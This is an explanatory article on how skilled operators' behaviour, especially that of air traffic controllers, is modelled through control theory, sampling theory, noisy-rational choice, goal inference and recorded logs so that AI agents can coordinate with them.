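# Human-machine teaming in control systems: how skilled operators' behaviour is captured for AI agents to coordinate with

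## Supervisory control and what it means to capture an operator's behaviour

In human-machine teaming for control systems, skilled people share control work with AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions in the same task. These people are called operators, and they include air traffic controllers, power station control room crews and people who supervise several drones at once. Few of them still steer anything by hand. Instead, they monitor automation and intervene occasionally. An agent working beside an operator needs some idea of what the operator will do next, so researchers record operators' behaviour and turn it into models that a computer can use. *Solution space path planning* (2026), which presents a route planner for air traffic control, attributes the small number of decision aids in real operation to controllers' limited acceptance of them. Controllers might more readily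 accept an aid that works the way they do, which is another reason to model their behaviour.

### From manual control to supervision

A driver keeping a car in its lane is using manual control. The driver sees the car drift, turns the wheel, sees the result and turns again, closing the control loop because each result informs the next action. In supervisory control, a computer closes that loop, and a person intermittently monitors and instructs the computer. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gives a strict definition and a broader one. In the strict definition, one or more operators set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer controls the process through its own sensors and effectors (the devices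 that act on the world). The broader definition also covers a computer that only condenses data for a display, or expands a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback to the supervisor. The term comes from the supervision of people, in which a supervisor gives general directives and staff work out the details and report back a summary.

The operator's work runs in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) counts diagnosing a problem as a separate step, for six in total, and notes that no single model covers them all. The computer may also advise the operator. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, presents it as answering the operator's questions and suggesting what to do. Such a suggestion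 is an advisory, an action that the machine proposes and the operator may accept, change or reject.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor", which makes it harder to model. A driver's frequent small corrections provide plenty of data, whereas a supervisor may touch nothing for many minutes. According to the same workshop, the number of control actions per hour also drops markedly as skill grows, so the best operators provide the least data, and much of their skill lies in not intervening.

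Process plants are the clearest case of supervisory control. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-risk Industrial Systems*, observe that plant operators usually have little or no manual control to exercise, so they must rely on displays rather than a hands-on feel for the process. Operators are there because the designer could not foresee every disturbance and needs someone on site to finish the design when an unforeseen one occurs. In the control of several unmanned vehicles, by contrast, one person and one coordinating computer direct many low-level controllers, each of which steers its own vehicle. Air traffic control fits the strict definition only loosely, since the controller speaks to pilots, who instruct the aircraft's computers. But the controller works in the same intermittent way, giving a heading and then attending to other things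 while the aircraft flies it, until something needs changing.

In an invented example, two airliners fly at the same altitude and at 480 knots, on tracks that cross at right angles. Each is 80 nautical miles from the crossing point, so both will reach it in ten minutes. They must stay 5 nautical miles apart. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper on a computer replica of UK airspace, gives this as the typical lateral standard for en route airspace, with 1,000 feet of vertical separation as the alternative. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the same lateral distance for most en route traffic in the US. The controller habitually leaves 7 nautical miles. She waits until the aircraft are five minutes from the crossing, turns one of them about 14 degrees so that it passes behind the other, and then returns it to its track. She is allowed to leave the extra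 distance. The UK government's *RA3228 Issue 5*, a rule for military air traffic, treats separation standards as minima, which controllers should increase when a pilot asks or when they see fit.

An optimiser, a program that searches for the least extra flying, would instead turn the same aircraft now, by a little over 5 degrees, and let the two pass just over 5 miles apart. In still air, the controller's solution adds about 2.5 nautical miles to the flight and the optimiser's adds about 0.6. The optimiser's route saves about 14 seconds.

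### Supervising a machine and teaming with it

A controller who hands the optimiser a sector and checks on it occasionally is supervising it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, treat supervisory control as the best-known form of an approach in which people allocate tasks to machines and then monitor them. They object that allocation makes the tasks look separable. In joint work, each party's actions repeatedly depend on the other's, and somebody has to manage that dependence.

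A human-machine team is one or more operators and one or more agents whose actions depend on each other and serve a shared goal. Definitions in the literature differ in detail, and researchers dispute whether "team" is the right word. The definition from the National Academies, a US advisory body, requires collaboration and coordination between people and AI systems. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a partnership with a shared objective, and reserves "human-autonomy teaming" for interdependent work with agents that have distinct roles. *Architectural Framework for Exploring Adaptive Human-Machine Teaming Options in Simulated Dynamic Environments* (2018) is stricter, requiring goals that neither side could achieve alone. That seems too strict. A controller can separate two aircraft without help, so under this definition she would not form a team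 with an agent that only helped her do it better.

Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. They distinguish hard and soft dependencies. A hard dependency arises when a party lacks something the job requires, as when a robot cannot lift a load by itself. A soft dependency is an opportunity to help, for example with a warning, word that one is running late, or a remark that it has started to rain. An agent that watches for a third aircraft while the controller deals with the first two meets a soft dependency.

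Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the psychological side with a pilot who readily trusts an autopilot but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone instead of a human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily verify, while the drone must decide for itself when to help.

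For joint work of this sort Johnson and colleagues set three requirements, each of which runs in both directions.

Observability means that each party shows the other the relevant parts of its status and of its knowledge of the team, the task and the environment, and can read what the other shows in return. The agent can easily show that it has noticed the converging pair. Reading the controller is harder, because a controller who has seen the conflict and plans to act in five minutes looks much like one who has missed it. Showing reasons can also affect compliance. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people complied twice as often with a planner's proposal to re-route an unmanned aircraft when they could see the reason for it.

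Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around its actions, and takes the other's likely actions into account. A model of the operator contributes to predictability because it lets the agent predict a turn at five minutes and stay silent at ten.

Directability is the capacity to direct the other party and to be directed by it. Directing includes giving commands, making suggestions, and offering information that is expected to change what the other party does. For example, the controller might tell the agent to keep 7 miles and pass behind, and the agent might warn her that a late turn will run into other traffic.

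Johnson and colleagues want enough of each to support the work, but point out that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. *Architectural Framework* discusses the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which shows the danger of having too little. An automatic system with false sensor readings forced the nose of a Boeing 737 down more than two dozen times in eleven minutes while the pilots fought it, and all 189 people on board died. The paper attributes the crash to a chain of causes, including an inadequate mental model of what was happening.

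Coordination also uses up effort, even when nothing goes wrong. Hedley, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams*, had people deflect balls with on-screen paddles, either in pairs (63 of them) or beside a program (288 people). Their measure of the cost compares the pair with two players who do not affect each other:

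C = p(A) × p(B) − p(AB)

Here p(A) and p(B) are the shares of balls that each player misses when playing separately, and p(AB) is the share that gets past the two together. If one player misses 20% and the other 30%, two independent players should let 6% through. A pair that lets 10% through scores −0.04, so it did worse than two independent players would. Both kinds of pair scored below zero, but two people did better than a person with a program. The human pairs also moved less in step, which probably helped, since paddles moving in step tend to make the same mistakes. The players were online volunteers at an arcade game who could not talk to each other, so we can infer little about a control room from the size of the loss in performance. But the fact that playing together made them worse is a reason to want a partner one can anticipate.

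### Three uses of an operator model

An operator model is a formal description that predicts what an operator will do, and sometimes when. It is easily confused with the operator's mental model, which is the operator's own picture of the plant or traffic. In the 1984 report, Sheridan distinguishes the two by adding to the diagram an observer whose model covers the operator, the process and the decision aid. Capturing an operator's behaviour means writing down the part of the observer's model that describes the operator and giving it to the machine.

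Sheridan and Hennessy warn that people often cannot describe what they know, even to themselves, and that their descriptions may contradict what they do, so asking operators is not enough to capture their behaviour. One recording is not enough either, because people tend not to do the same task the same way twice. *Architectural Framework* attributes this variation to fatigue, lost focus and sometimes a decision to ignore instructions. Many operator models therefore take the form of a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions.

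The first use of an operator model is to predict what the operator will do. The agent has its own way of solving the problem and uses the model to coordinate with the operator. Sheridan and Hennessy were describing this use when they wrote that an assisting computer needs a model of the operator's decision style and preferences. Predicting when the operator will act matters as much as predicting which action they will choose, and accuracy can be misleading. If a controller acts once in ten minutes, a model that predicts "no action" for every minute is useless despite being right nine times out of ten.

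A second use is imitation, in which the agent does, or proposes, what the operator would have done. Its appeal is that the agent's behaviour is familiar to operators. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) compared two agents and found that the one with rules drawn partly from experts scored higher for its controlling, because professionals could recognise its techniques more easily. Unlike a forecaster, an imitator must choose an action in every situation its own decisions lead to, including those a human operator would have avoided.

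A model of human behaviour can also serve as a training partner. An agent that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than busy controllers can give it, so developers let it practise with such a model, called a human proxy. The proxy must respond believably to whatever the agent tries. Early in training the agent will try things no colleague ever would, so recordings of people working together don't contain the right responses.

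All three uses face a limit that Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984 using Jens Rasmussen's three categories of behaviour. In skill-based behaviour the operator acts smoothly and automatically, in rule-based behaviour they respond to a familiar pattern with a familiar sequence of actions, and in knowledge-based behaviour they weigh goals and strategies afresh. Sheridan and Hennessy thought that only the first two could be modelled. Methods have changed a great deal since, but part of the difficulty is a shortage of examples. Converging aircraft are routine, and a busy unit could record hundreds of cases. An unforeseen disturbance may provide one example or none, yet Rasmussen and Goodstein say that such disturbances are the reason the operator is there.

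### What "optimised" can mean

Most developers want optimised human behaviour, meaning behaviour that someone has improved or selected before use, rather than a copy of an operator with every lapse included. "Optimised" has three senses here, and each leads to a different proposal in the case of the two airliners.

In one sense, the behaviour to capture is that of the best operators, so somebody has to decide who is best, and by what measure, before any learning starts. Suppose the unit's instructors think most highly of a controller who acts seven minutes before the crossing and leaves 6 miles. The agent would propose that controller's solution, a turn of about 9 degrees, to whoever is on duty. The proposal may surprise the controller on duty even if it is better than her own solution.

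Capturing an operator's behaviour can also mean capturing her own policy without its random errors. The controller aims for a margin of 7 miles, but she gets 6.1 on one day and 8.2 on another, and once she turned the aircraft late because a telephone rang. An agent that averages out these variations always proposes 14 degrees at five minutes and a margin of 7 miles. Errors are hard to tell from judgements, however, and the 8.2 may have been a deliberate response to rough weather. Averaging also leaves consistent faults in place, because it removes only variation. It can do harm when the resulting model is used as a training partner, since another agent that has practised only with an error-free partner has never had to notice a late turn.

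The remaining sense is the best that human limits allow. Suppose that the separation the controller achieves scatters around her target with a standard deviation of 0.8 miles, because she cannot judge the wind exactly or know how promptly a pilot will turn. Suppose also that she wants her first instruction to be enough in all but about one encounter in 160. If the scatter follows a normal curve, she must aim 2.5 standard deviations above the minimum:

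5 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 7

On this account, her 7 miles is the right target for someone with her precision rather than a quirk. If a better display halved her scatter, the same reasoning would give 6 miles, so the agent would propose a margin she has never used. Simulator experiments are needed to establish whether real controllers arrive at their margins this way.

The optimiser's turn of 5 degrees is the best solution by an engineer's objective, and no human behaviour went into it. It adds much less flying distance than the other solutions. But the engineer chose that objective, and Sheridan and Hennessy remark that there are usually as many objective functions as there are people, none of which anyone can state precisely. Professionals may also hold the result to a stricter standard than the legal minimum. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing*, the agents never let two aircraft come too close, but the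 assessors still noted six failures to ensure separation. They might make the same criticism of a pass at just over 5 miles, which leaves almost no margin if the wind shifts. The optimiser's plan also scores low on strategic conformance, the match between a machine's proposed solution and the one the operator would have chosen. A low score means that the controller may be reluctant to accept the plan, but it doesn't show whether the controller or the optimiser has the better solution.

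Researchers can use theory to work out what an operator with given limits ought to do. Observation of real work shows what operators do, including their habitual short-cuts, but researchers cannot vary the conditions. Laboratory studies can isolate a single mechanism, though Sheridan and Hennessy hold that no design should be based on them alone. A simulator can present the same conflict to twenty professionals, but emergencies that are rare in real work are no longer rare in the simulator. Experiments with trained agents test whether practice with a proxy carries over to people, professionals assess the work against the standard of their trade, and reviews show which findings recur across studies.

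## Theory: the operator as an optimiser with human limits

The mathematical theory of operators began with manual control, because engineers can measure continuous steering many times a second. Most of the theory dates from the 1960s. Its central claim is that trained people perform about as well as their delays, imprecise senses and unsteady hands allow. If that is right, an engineer who knows the task and the limits can calculate an operator's behaviour without recording it. That would be very useful in supervisory control, where recordings of skilled operators contain few actions.

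### The crossover model

In the standard laboratory task, a person moves a stick to keep a dot centred. The dot shows the error between a vehicle's position and its target, which moves unpredictably. Engineers call this compensatory tracking because the person sees only the error and can only compensate for it.

People respond differently to slow and fast wobbles in the error, so engineers describe an operator by a frequency response, which gives the gain (how strongly the operator responds to a wobble) and the phase (how far the response lags behind it) at each frequency ω. This response depends on the machine as well as the person. When the stick sets the vehicle's speed, people move it roughly in proportion to the error. When the stick sets acceleration, they also react to how fast the error is changing, since the vehicle will keep moving after they centre the stick. When it sets position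 directly, they smooth the error over time.

Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that these adjustments leave the combination of person and machine nearly unchanged. If H_p is the operator's frequency response and H_c is the machine's, then

H_p(jω) × H_c(jω) ≈ ω_c·e^(−jωτ)/(jω)

Here j is the square root of −1, τ is the operator's effective delay, and ω_c is the crossover frequency, at which the gain around the loop falls to 1. The formula holds near that frequency. Dividing by jω makes the loop respond strongly to slow errors and weakly to fast ones, with a constant lag of 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle. The exponential term adds a lag that grows with frequency, without changing the gain.

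At a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second, a wobble repeats about every 1.6 seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds adds a lag of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. Adding the constant 90 degrees gives a total lag of 136 degrees. If the lag reached 180 degrees, each correction would arrive half a cycle late and push the error further in the direction it was already going, so the wobble would sustain itself. The phase margin is how far the lag is from that point, here 180 − 136 = 44 degrees.

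The loop is stable with a margin of 44 degrees, and it could absorb about 0.19 seconds of extra delay before it began to oscillate. If a video link added 0.2 seconds, the operator would have to respond more gently and would follow the target less closely. Even without the link, responding twice as strongly would make the loop unstable, because crossover would rise to 8 radians per second, where the existing delay alone adds 92 degrees of lag.

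The formula also predicts the size of the operator's error. For slow movements, the fraction of the target's movement that remains as error is roughly ω/ω_c. If the target's movement is spread evenly over frequencies up to 1 radian per second, the mean squared error is about a third of (1/4)², or 2% of the target's mean squared movement, so the typical error is about a seventh of the typical movement.

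The crossover model's result is impressive for a formula with two parameters, but the task is narrow. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) conclude in their review of the field, *Manual control cybernetics*, that single-loop compensatory tracking is the only task with accepted, universal models, and then only for well-trained people. In that task the operator sees only the error, whereas a driver can see the bend ahead and start turning before any error appears. The same group's *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (2019) also restricts the crossover model to displays that show only the error.

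Smaller changes also matter. In *Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation* (2025), tracking was better when the trajectory moved along one axis at a time than along three at once, and the fitted model's parameters differed between the two cases. Modellers still treat the person as fixed for convenience. *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification* (2026), for example, assumes that a pilot's parameters stay constant.

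### The optimal control model

The crossover model describes the result of people's adaptation. Kleinman, Baron and Levison (1971), in *A control theoretic approach to manned-vehicle systems analysis*, tried to derive the adaptation itself by assuming that the operator behaves optimally within human psychophysical limits. Baron, in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control Model*, adds that the operator must be well trained and well motivated, and that "optimal" is relative to the operator's own understanding of the task.

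The model follows information from the display to the hand. Suppose a pilot is holding an altitude. The altimeter shows y, but what reaches the pilot's decision-making is a late and noisy version of it:

y_p(t) = y(t − τ) + v(t − τ)

The noise v stands for imprecise perception and limited attention. When the pilot divides attention among several instruments, the modeller raises the noise on each of them.

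The pilot then estimates what the aircraft is doing. The model uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement according to how reliable each is. If the pilot expects to be 40 feet low, the instrument indicates 60, and the two are equally uncertain, the estimate is 50. A less reliable reading would leave it closer to 40. Because the reading is also out of date, a predictor moves the estimate forward by τ, using the pilot's knowledge of how the aircraft responds.

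The next step turns the estimate into an action. The intended control movement is u = −L·x̂, where x̂ is the estimated state of the aircraft and L is a set of weights. The modeller calculates the weights that minimise a cost, typically

J = E[e² + g·(du/dt)²]

where E means the average, e is the altitude error and g sets the penalty for moving the controls quickly. A large g produces a relaxed pilot who tolerates some error. Finally, motor noise makes the actual movement differ a little from the intended one, and a lag smooths it, since muscles cannot change force instantly.

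Baron reports that the model closely matched data from three basic tracking tasks, with almost the same human limits in each. This matters because a modeller who could choose new limits for every task could fit nearly any data. For short-runway landings, Kleinman and Killingsworth made their predictions before comparing them with the test data, and the agreement was very good. In another experiment, people controlled four systems at once, looking directly at one display and following the others with peripheral vision. The model predicted their total score well but their scores on the individual systems less well. According to Baron, different ways of dividing attention gave nearly the same total, so people had little reason to find the best one.

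Mulder and colleagues are much less favourable, saying that optimal control models of the operator have too many parameters for experiments to validate. Both assessments can be right. Accurate scores show that the model works as a whole, but if noisier vision with one cost function produces the same stick movements as sharper vision with another, the scores can't show which combination describes the pilot. This matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what the pilot is trying to achieve, though hardly at all to someone designing a cockpit display.

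### From steering to deciding when to look

A supervisor spends far more time looking than steering, so theorists needed a model of looking. John Senders proposed one in the 1960s, and *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes and tests it. The model rests on the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, which states that a signal whose highest frequency is W hertz can be reconstructed from regular samples taken at least 2W times per second. A needle that wobbles no faster than once every two seconds (0.5 Hz) therefore needs a look every second. If the observer can also see how fast the needle is moving, half as many looks are enough.

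Senders had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. The students' rate of looking at a dial rose by 2.44 looks per second for each extra hertz of bandwidth, fairly close to the predicted 2. In later experiments with six dials, the increase was only 0.61 looks per second per hertz, so people looked at the fast dials less than the theory predicted and at the slow ones more. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and modern eye trackers, and found increases between 0.61 and 0.68.

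The average slope hides variation in how the students looked at the dials. They looked at irregular intervals, and two to three times as often at a needle close to the threshold they were watching for as at one 45 degrees away. The slope also depended on the layout of the dials. It was 1.00 when the fast dials were mostly in the middle, where they were easy to reach, and 0.44 in the layout that required the most eye movement. The students caught only about half of the threshold crossings, so their looking habits are a poor model of expert monitoring.

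Other theories account for this better. In Carbonell's queuing model, the operator can look at only one instrument at a time and chooses the one with the highest risk. Risk is the probability that the instrument has crossed its limit since the last look, multiplied by the severity of the consequences of missing it. An air traffic controller who looks at one converging pair of aircraft postpones looking at every other pair. The SEEV model combines saliency (how much something stands out), effort, expectancy (how often it changes) and value. Eisma and colleagues report widespread experimental support for SEEV.

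Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, worked out how long a supervisor should wait between looks, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls at each one. The method, Bayesian preposterior analysis, calculates what a look is worth before anyone takes it, by averaging over everything it might reveal. In a simple invented case, the expected squared error of a process grows by 1 unit per minute after each reset. Over an interval of T minutes it averages T/2. If each look costs 8 units, then the cost per minute is

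8/T + T/2

This is lowest at T = 4 minutes, where it equals 4. It rises to about 4.2 with a look every three minutes and to 5 with a look every two minutes.

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, ran an experiment in which the cost was the price of looking plus the mean squared error. People consistently fell short of the optimum, and they tended to avoid long sampling intervals even when those were best. *Costly information sampling* (2019) found that people in a pointing task where information cost money adjusted correctly when prices changed, but almost all still bought too much. Clarke and Hunt found, in three experiments with very different methods, that people were surprisingly poor at deciding when to divide their effort between goals and when to concentrate on one.

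These results do not refute the whole approach, since looking every three minutes instead of four wastes only 4% in the invented case, a loss few people would notice. But the errors are all in the same direction, so they are not just noise around the optimum. An agent that took an early look as a sign of worry would often mistake ordinary caution for alarm.

Experiments on tracking support the form of the control loop, the size of the errors and much of the effect of shared attention. Some of this carries over to monitoring. Baron describes studies by Gai and Curry, who replaced the model's steering part with a decision rule and predicted how quickly people would detect failures in a simple laboratory task and a simulated automatic landing approach. Muralidharan and Baron later modelled one operator supervising several remotely piloted vehicles, but did not test the model experimentally.

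Applying the theory to supervision as a whole therefore relies on some unverified assumptions. Baron himself warns that people may optimise a different criterion from the one the theorist chose, and that assuming a perfect internal model causes problems with people still in training. Even an experienced plant operator is in some ways like a trainee when facing a disturbance for the first time.

### Computational rationality and noisy choice

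Modern theories keep the idea of an optimum within limits but apply it to any kind of decision. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, who use delay-limited simulated partners to train agents, define computational rationality as maximising utility under cognitive and physical limits. In symbols,

π* = the policy π in Π that maximises E[U(π)]

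where U is utility and Π contains only the policies that a person with those limits could carry out. The controller from the earlier example fits this description if her 7-mile target is the margin that her scatter of 0.8 miles calls for.

A rival explanation is satisficing, which *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes as accepting an option once its payoff passes a threshold, without knowing whether it is the best. A controller who satisfices might keep 7 miles because it has always worked. The two explanations predict the same behaviour today, but their predictions could differ after a change of equipment. If a new display halved her scatter, a computationally rational controller would move to 6 miles, while one who satisfices might well stay at 7.

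Neither account explains why the same person makes different choices in the same situation. The noisily rational model does this by giving every action some probability:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including its later consequences, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any action, and as β grows they become almost certain to choose the best one.

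Suppose the controller considers three plans for the two airliners. She assigns a penalty of 1 for each extra mile flown and 20 if a second instruction is needed. For simplicity, the scatter of 0.8 miles applies to every plan.

| Plan | Extra miles | Chance of a second instruction | Q | Probability at β = 0.5 | Probability at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14° turn at five minutes, 7-mile pass | 2.5 | 0.6% | −2.6 | 59% | 92% |
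| 9° turn at seven minutes, 6-mile pass | 1.3 | 11% | −3.4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5° turn now, 5-mile pass | 0.6 | 50% | −10.6 | 1% | almost 0 |

An agent using this model would predict the 7-mile plan with either value of β. At β = 3 it could safely rely on that prediction, but at β = 0.5 it would also have to prepare for the 6-mile plan, which begins two minutes earlier.

The model assumes that serious mistakes are rare and minor ones common. That is often reasonable, but some lapses are equally likely whatever their consequences. For example, a telephone call that delays a turn is no less likely to come when the turn is urgent. The simplest version also treats each choice as independent, but the people in the sampling experiments repeatedly erred in the same direction. Laidlaw and Dragan, whose work Simmons and colleagues discuss, address this by assigning probabilities to whole policies instead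 of single actions. Under this approach, a person who has been cautious all morning will probably be cautious in the afternoon.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

The theories so far calculate behaviour from an objective. Sheridan and Rouse also worked backwards from behaviour. They looked for the task parameters that would have made each person's behaviour closest to optimal, and used the difference between these and the real parameters to measure how far that person was from the optimum. In the invented sampling case, someone who looks every two minutes would be behaving optimally if the penalty for a look were 2 units instead of 8, or if the process drifted four times as fast as it does. So the person may not mind looking, or may think the process drifts faster than it does, and the timing of the looks isn't enough to tell which.

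Inverse optimal control applies this reasoning to control tasks by searching for the cost function that an observed control strategy would minimise. Inverse reinforcement learning does the same for sequences of decisions. The analyst usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as miles flown and second instructions, and looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Statistical methods such as hidden Markov models can describe behaviour without any objective, but an agent could use an inferred objective to work out what the operator would want in a situation that no recording covers.

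Suppose that in 100 encounters like the one above, the controller chose the 7-mile plan 92 times and the 6-mile plan 8 times. Under the noisily rational model, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value:

ln(92/8) ≈ 2.4 = β × (Q₇ − Q₆)

If β is 3, the difference in value is 0.8, and she weighs a second instruction as heavily as about 20 miles. If β is 0.5, the difference is 4.9, and she weighs it as heavily as about 60 miles. The record fits both values, so she may dislike second instructions moderately and choose reliably, or dislike them strongly and choose erratically.

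A different encounter could separate these two explanations. If she has to choose between two equally safe routes, one a mile longer than the other, she will take the shorter one 95% of the time with β = 3 but only 62% of the time with β = 0.5. Posing queries for which the competing explanations predict different answers is a practical way to learn more than from routine traffic.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that more well-chosen cases would not solve the problem. They divide a person into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's errors and biases. Observation can reveal at most the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many different pairs produce the same policy, some of them absurd. The controller might be perfectly rational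 and want to do exactly what she does, including turning late when the telephone rings. She might want nothing at all and act purely from habit. Or she might want the opposite of what she appears to want and always choose the worst action for getting it. Since each pair reproduces her whole policy, even a record of what she would do in every possible situation would not rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, doesn't help. A computer program that describes one of the absurd pairs needs only her policy and a few more lines, so it is close to the shortest possible. The sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes, so it will probably be longer.

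How much this matters depends on what the model is for. An agent that only predicts the controller's actions in familiar traffic needs to know her policy, but not whether a late turn was a preference or a slip. An agent that is supposed to follow her policy without its errors must also know which parts are errors, and if the argument is right, it cannot learn this from her behaviour. She may not even have a settled objective. In his 1984 report, Sheridan included working out what one wants among a supervisor's tasks, and he was developing a method for studying how people do it.

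One reply is to add assumptions, for instance that people make few mistakes in easy cases, or that their errors are random. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions are necessary but argue that they have to come from outside the behavioural data. Some are easy to defend, such as the assumption that the controller does not want to be interrupted by the telephone. The assumption of random errors is weaker, because the sampling experiments contradict it, and an analyst who relied on it would conclude that people who look too often enjoy looking.

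An agent that acts on a mistaken assumption about its operator can also perform worse. *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) simulated a controller that infers its operator's type from how much weight the operator gives to different cues. When the simulated operators reversed that weighting after 60 seconds, a controller that assumed stable operators kept its first inference. For about 30 seconds it did worse than a controller with fixed settings, and it had only partly recovered by the end of the session. When the operator model allowed for slight drift, the controller recovered within about 35 seconds. It therefore seems wise to build in some doubt about the operator model, although the operators were simulated and the designers mostly knew their possible types.

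Asking the controller questions worked in the example with two routes because both explanations already assumed she was noisily rational. It helps less with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Her answers are themselves behaviour, so an analyst needs some theory of how she produces them, and operators' descriptions of their work can contradict what they do. In practice, it is reasonable to assume that a professional who says she wants a wide margin does want one. This is still an assumption, but colleagues and instructors can challenge it.

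Known physiological limits are the most reliable basis for explaining an operator's behaviour, because researchers can measure them separately from that behaviour. Simmons and colleagues prefer observable limits to hidden reward preferences for this reason. They estimate that perceiving and deciding takes 80–110 milliseconds and moving takes about 70, for a total of 140–190 milliseconds when the ranges of both are included. These limits can therefore explain why a pilot's correction comes 150 milliseconds after an error, without assuming that the pilot preferred to wait.

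Such limits explain much of what people do in tracking tasks but very little of what they do in supervision. The air traffic controller waits five minutes before turning the aircraft, about 1,500 times as long as a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. Limits such as her workload at that moment or the amount of traffic she can keep in mind might explain her wait, but Wang and Pinto report that workload, trust and similar hidden states are difficult to define precisely or measure directly. Without such measurements, the same recordings support both the explanation that she waits because she is busy and the explanation that she prefers to see how the traffic develops.

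## Observation: interviews, recordings and models built from interaction logs

To find out why an air traffic controller waits before turning an aircraft, an observer could ask her, record what else she is doing at the time, or compare many of her past decisions. Each method misses something, so projects often combine them.

### Asking operators

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for identifying the mental demands of a job. The analyst reads the manuals, watches the work and interviews experienced people about their goals and decisions. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, used a version called goal-directed task analysis with crews of remotely piloted aircraft. This method links each goal to the decisions it involves, each decision to the information it requires, and each piece of information to data that the aircraft's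 systems can record. A modeller can use these links to choose which signals to record when hundreds are available. Interviews can also supply an agent's rules directly, as they did for one of the two air traffic agents mentioned earlier.

A critical-incident interview covers one difficult event. The interviewer takes the operator through it several times, builds a timeline, and asks what the operator noticed, expected and considered doing at each point. The method suits rare events, which months of recording might not contain. But it relies on memory, and people who know how an event ended tend to remember the warning signs as clearer than they were.

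Skilled operators often cannot describe what they do because practice has made it automatic. A trainee applies rules one at a time and can recite them, but after thousands of cases a controller recognises a pattern and responds without going through the steps. If pressed for a reason, she may give the one she learned in training, even if she now relies on a different cue. Schneider remarks that many experts answer "it depends" and then list all the considerations. That answer is probably accurate, but a modeller cannot write it down as a rule.

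In *Predictive models of human supervisory control behavioral patterns using hidden semi-Markov models*, Boussemart and Cummings (2011) say that extracting rules from experts takes a long time and may build one expert's bias into the system. They prefer to learn patterns from recorded behaviour.

### What recordings contain

Interface logs are the easiest recordings to make, because the software saves every click and its time without any extra work from the operator. The logs do not show what the operator looked at, considered or decided against.

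In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme use a log that records, at each time step, which vehicle the operator is attending to and what state every vehicle is in. From this they estimate how vehicles behave with and without attention, which vehicle the operator chooses next, and how long the operator takes to switch. A simulation that combines these estimates can predict the effect of a new interface or more capable vehicles. But the switching time includes both choosing the next vehicle and simply monitoring the team. They say that separating the two would require knowing the operator's intentions, which the log does not record.

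Eye tracking fills part of this gap by recording where people look, although someone can look at a number without taking it in. Adding eye-tracking data to a model can also make its predictions worse. Boussemart (2011), in *Predictive Models of Procedural Human Supervisory Control Behavior*, recorded clicks and eye movements during a five-minute planning task and fitted one model to the clicks alone and another to both. The clicks-only model predicted the next action correctly about 81% of the time. The combined model correctly predicted about 68% of all events, but only about 10% of actions.

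Boussemart attributes the drop to noise in the eye data, but the way he combined the data probably contributed too. He merged 7,550 eye-tracking events and 2,050 clicks into one sequence, so nearly four in five events were glances, and a model that predicts the most likely next event will usually predict a glance. The result is a good reason not to merge the two this way, but it doesn't show that gaze is useless for predicting actions. A model that used glances only as input for predicting the next click might do better.

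Physiological measures, such as heart rate and skin conductance, can be recorded even when the operator isn't using the controls. Boussemart suggests them for work like monitoring a nuclear plant at full power, where an interaction log may be almost empty. They can indicate that a person is aroused, but not why. A raised heart rate could come from a heavy workload, worry about one aircraft or having just climbed the stairs. Recordings of team speech are more specific, since colleagues tell each other what they have noticed and what they plan to do. However, a practised team says little about routine matters, and silence may mean that everyone agrees or that nobody has noticed the problem.

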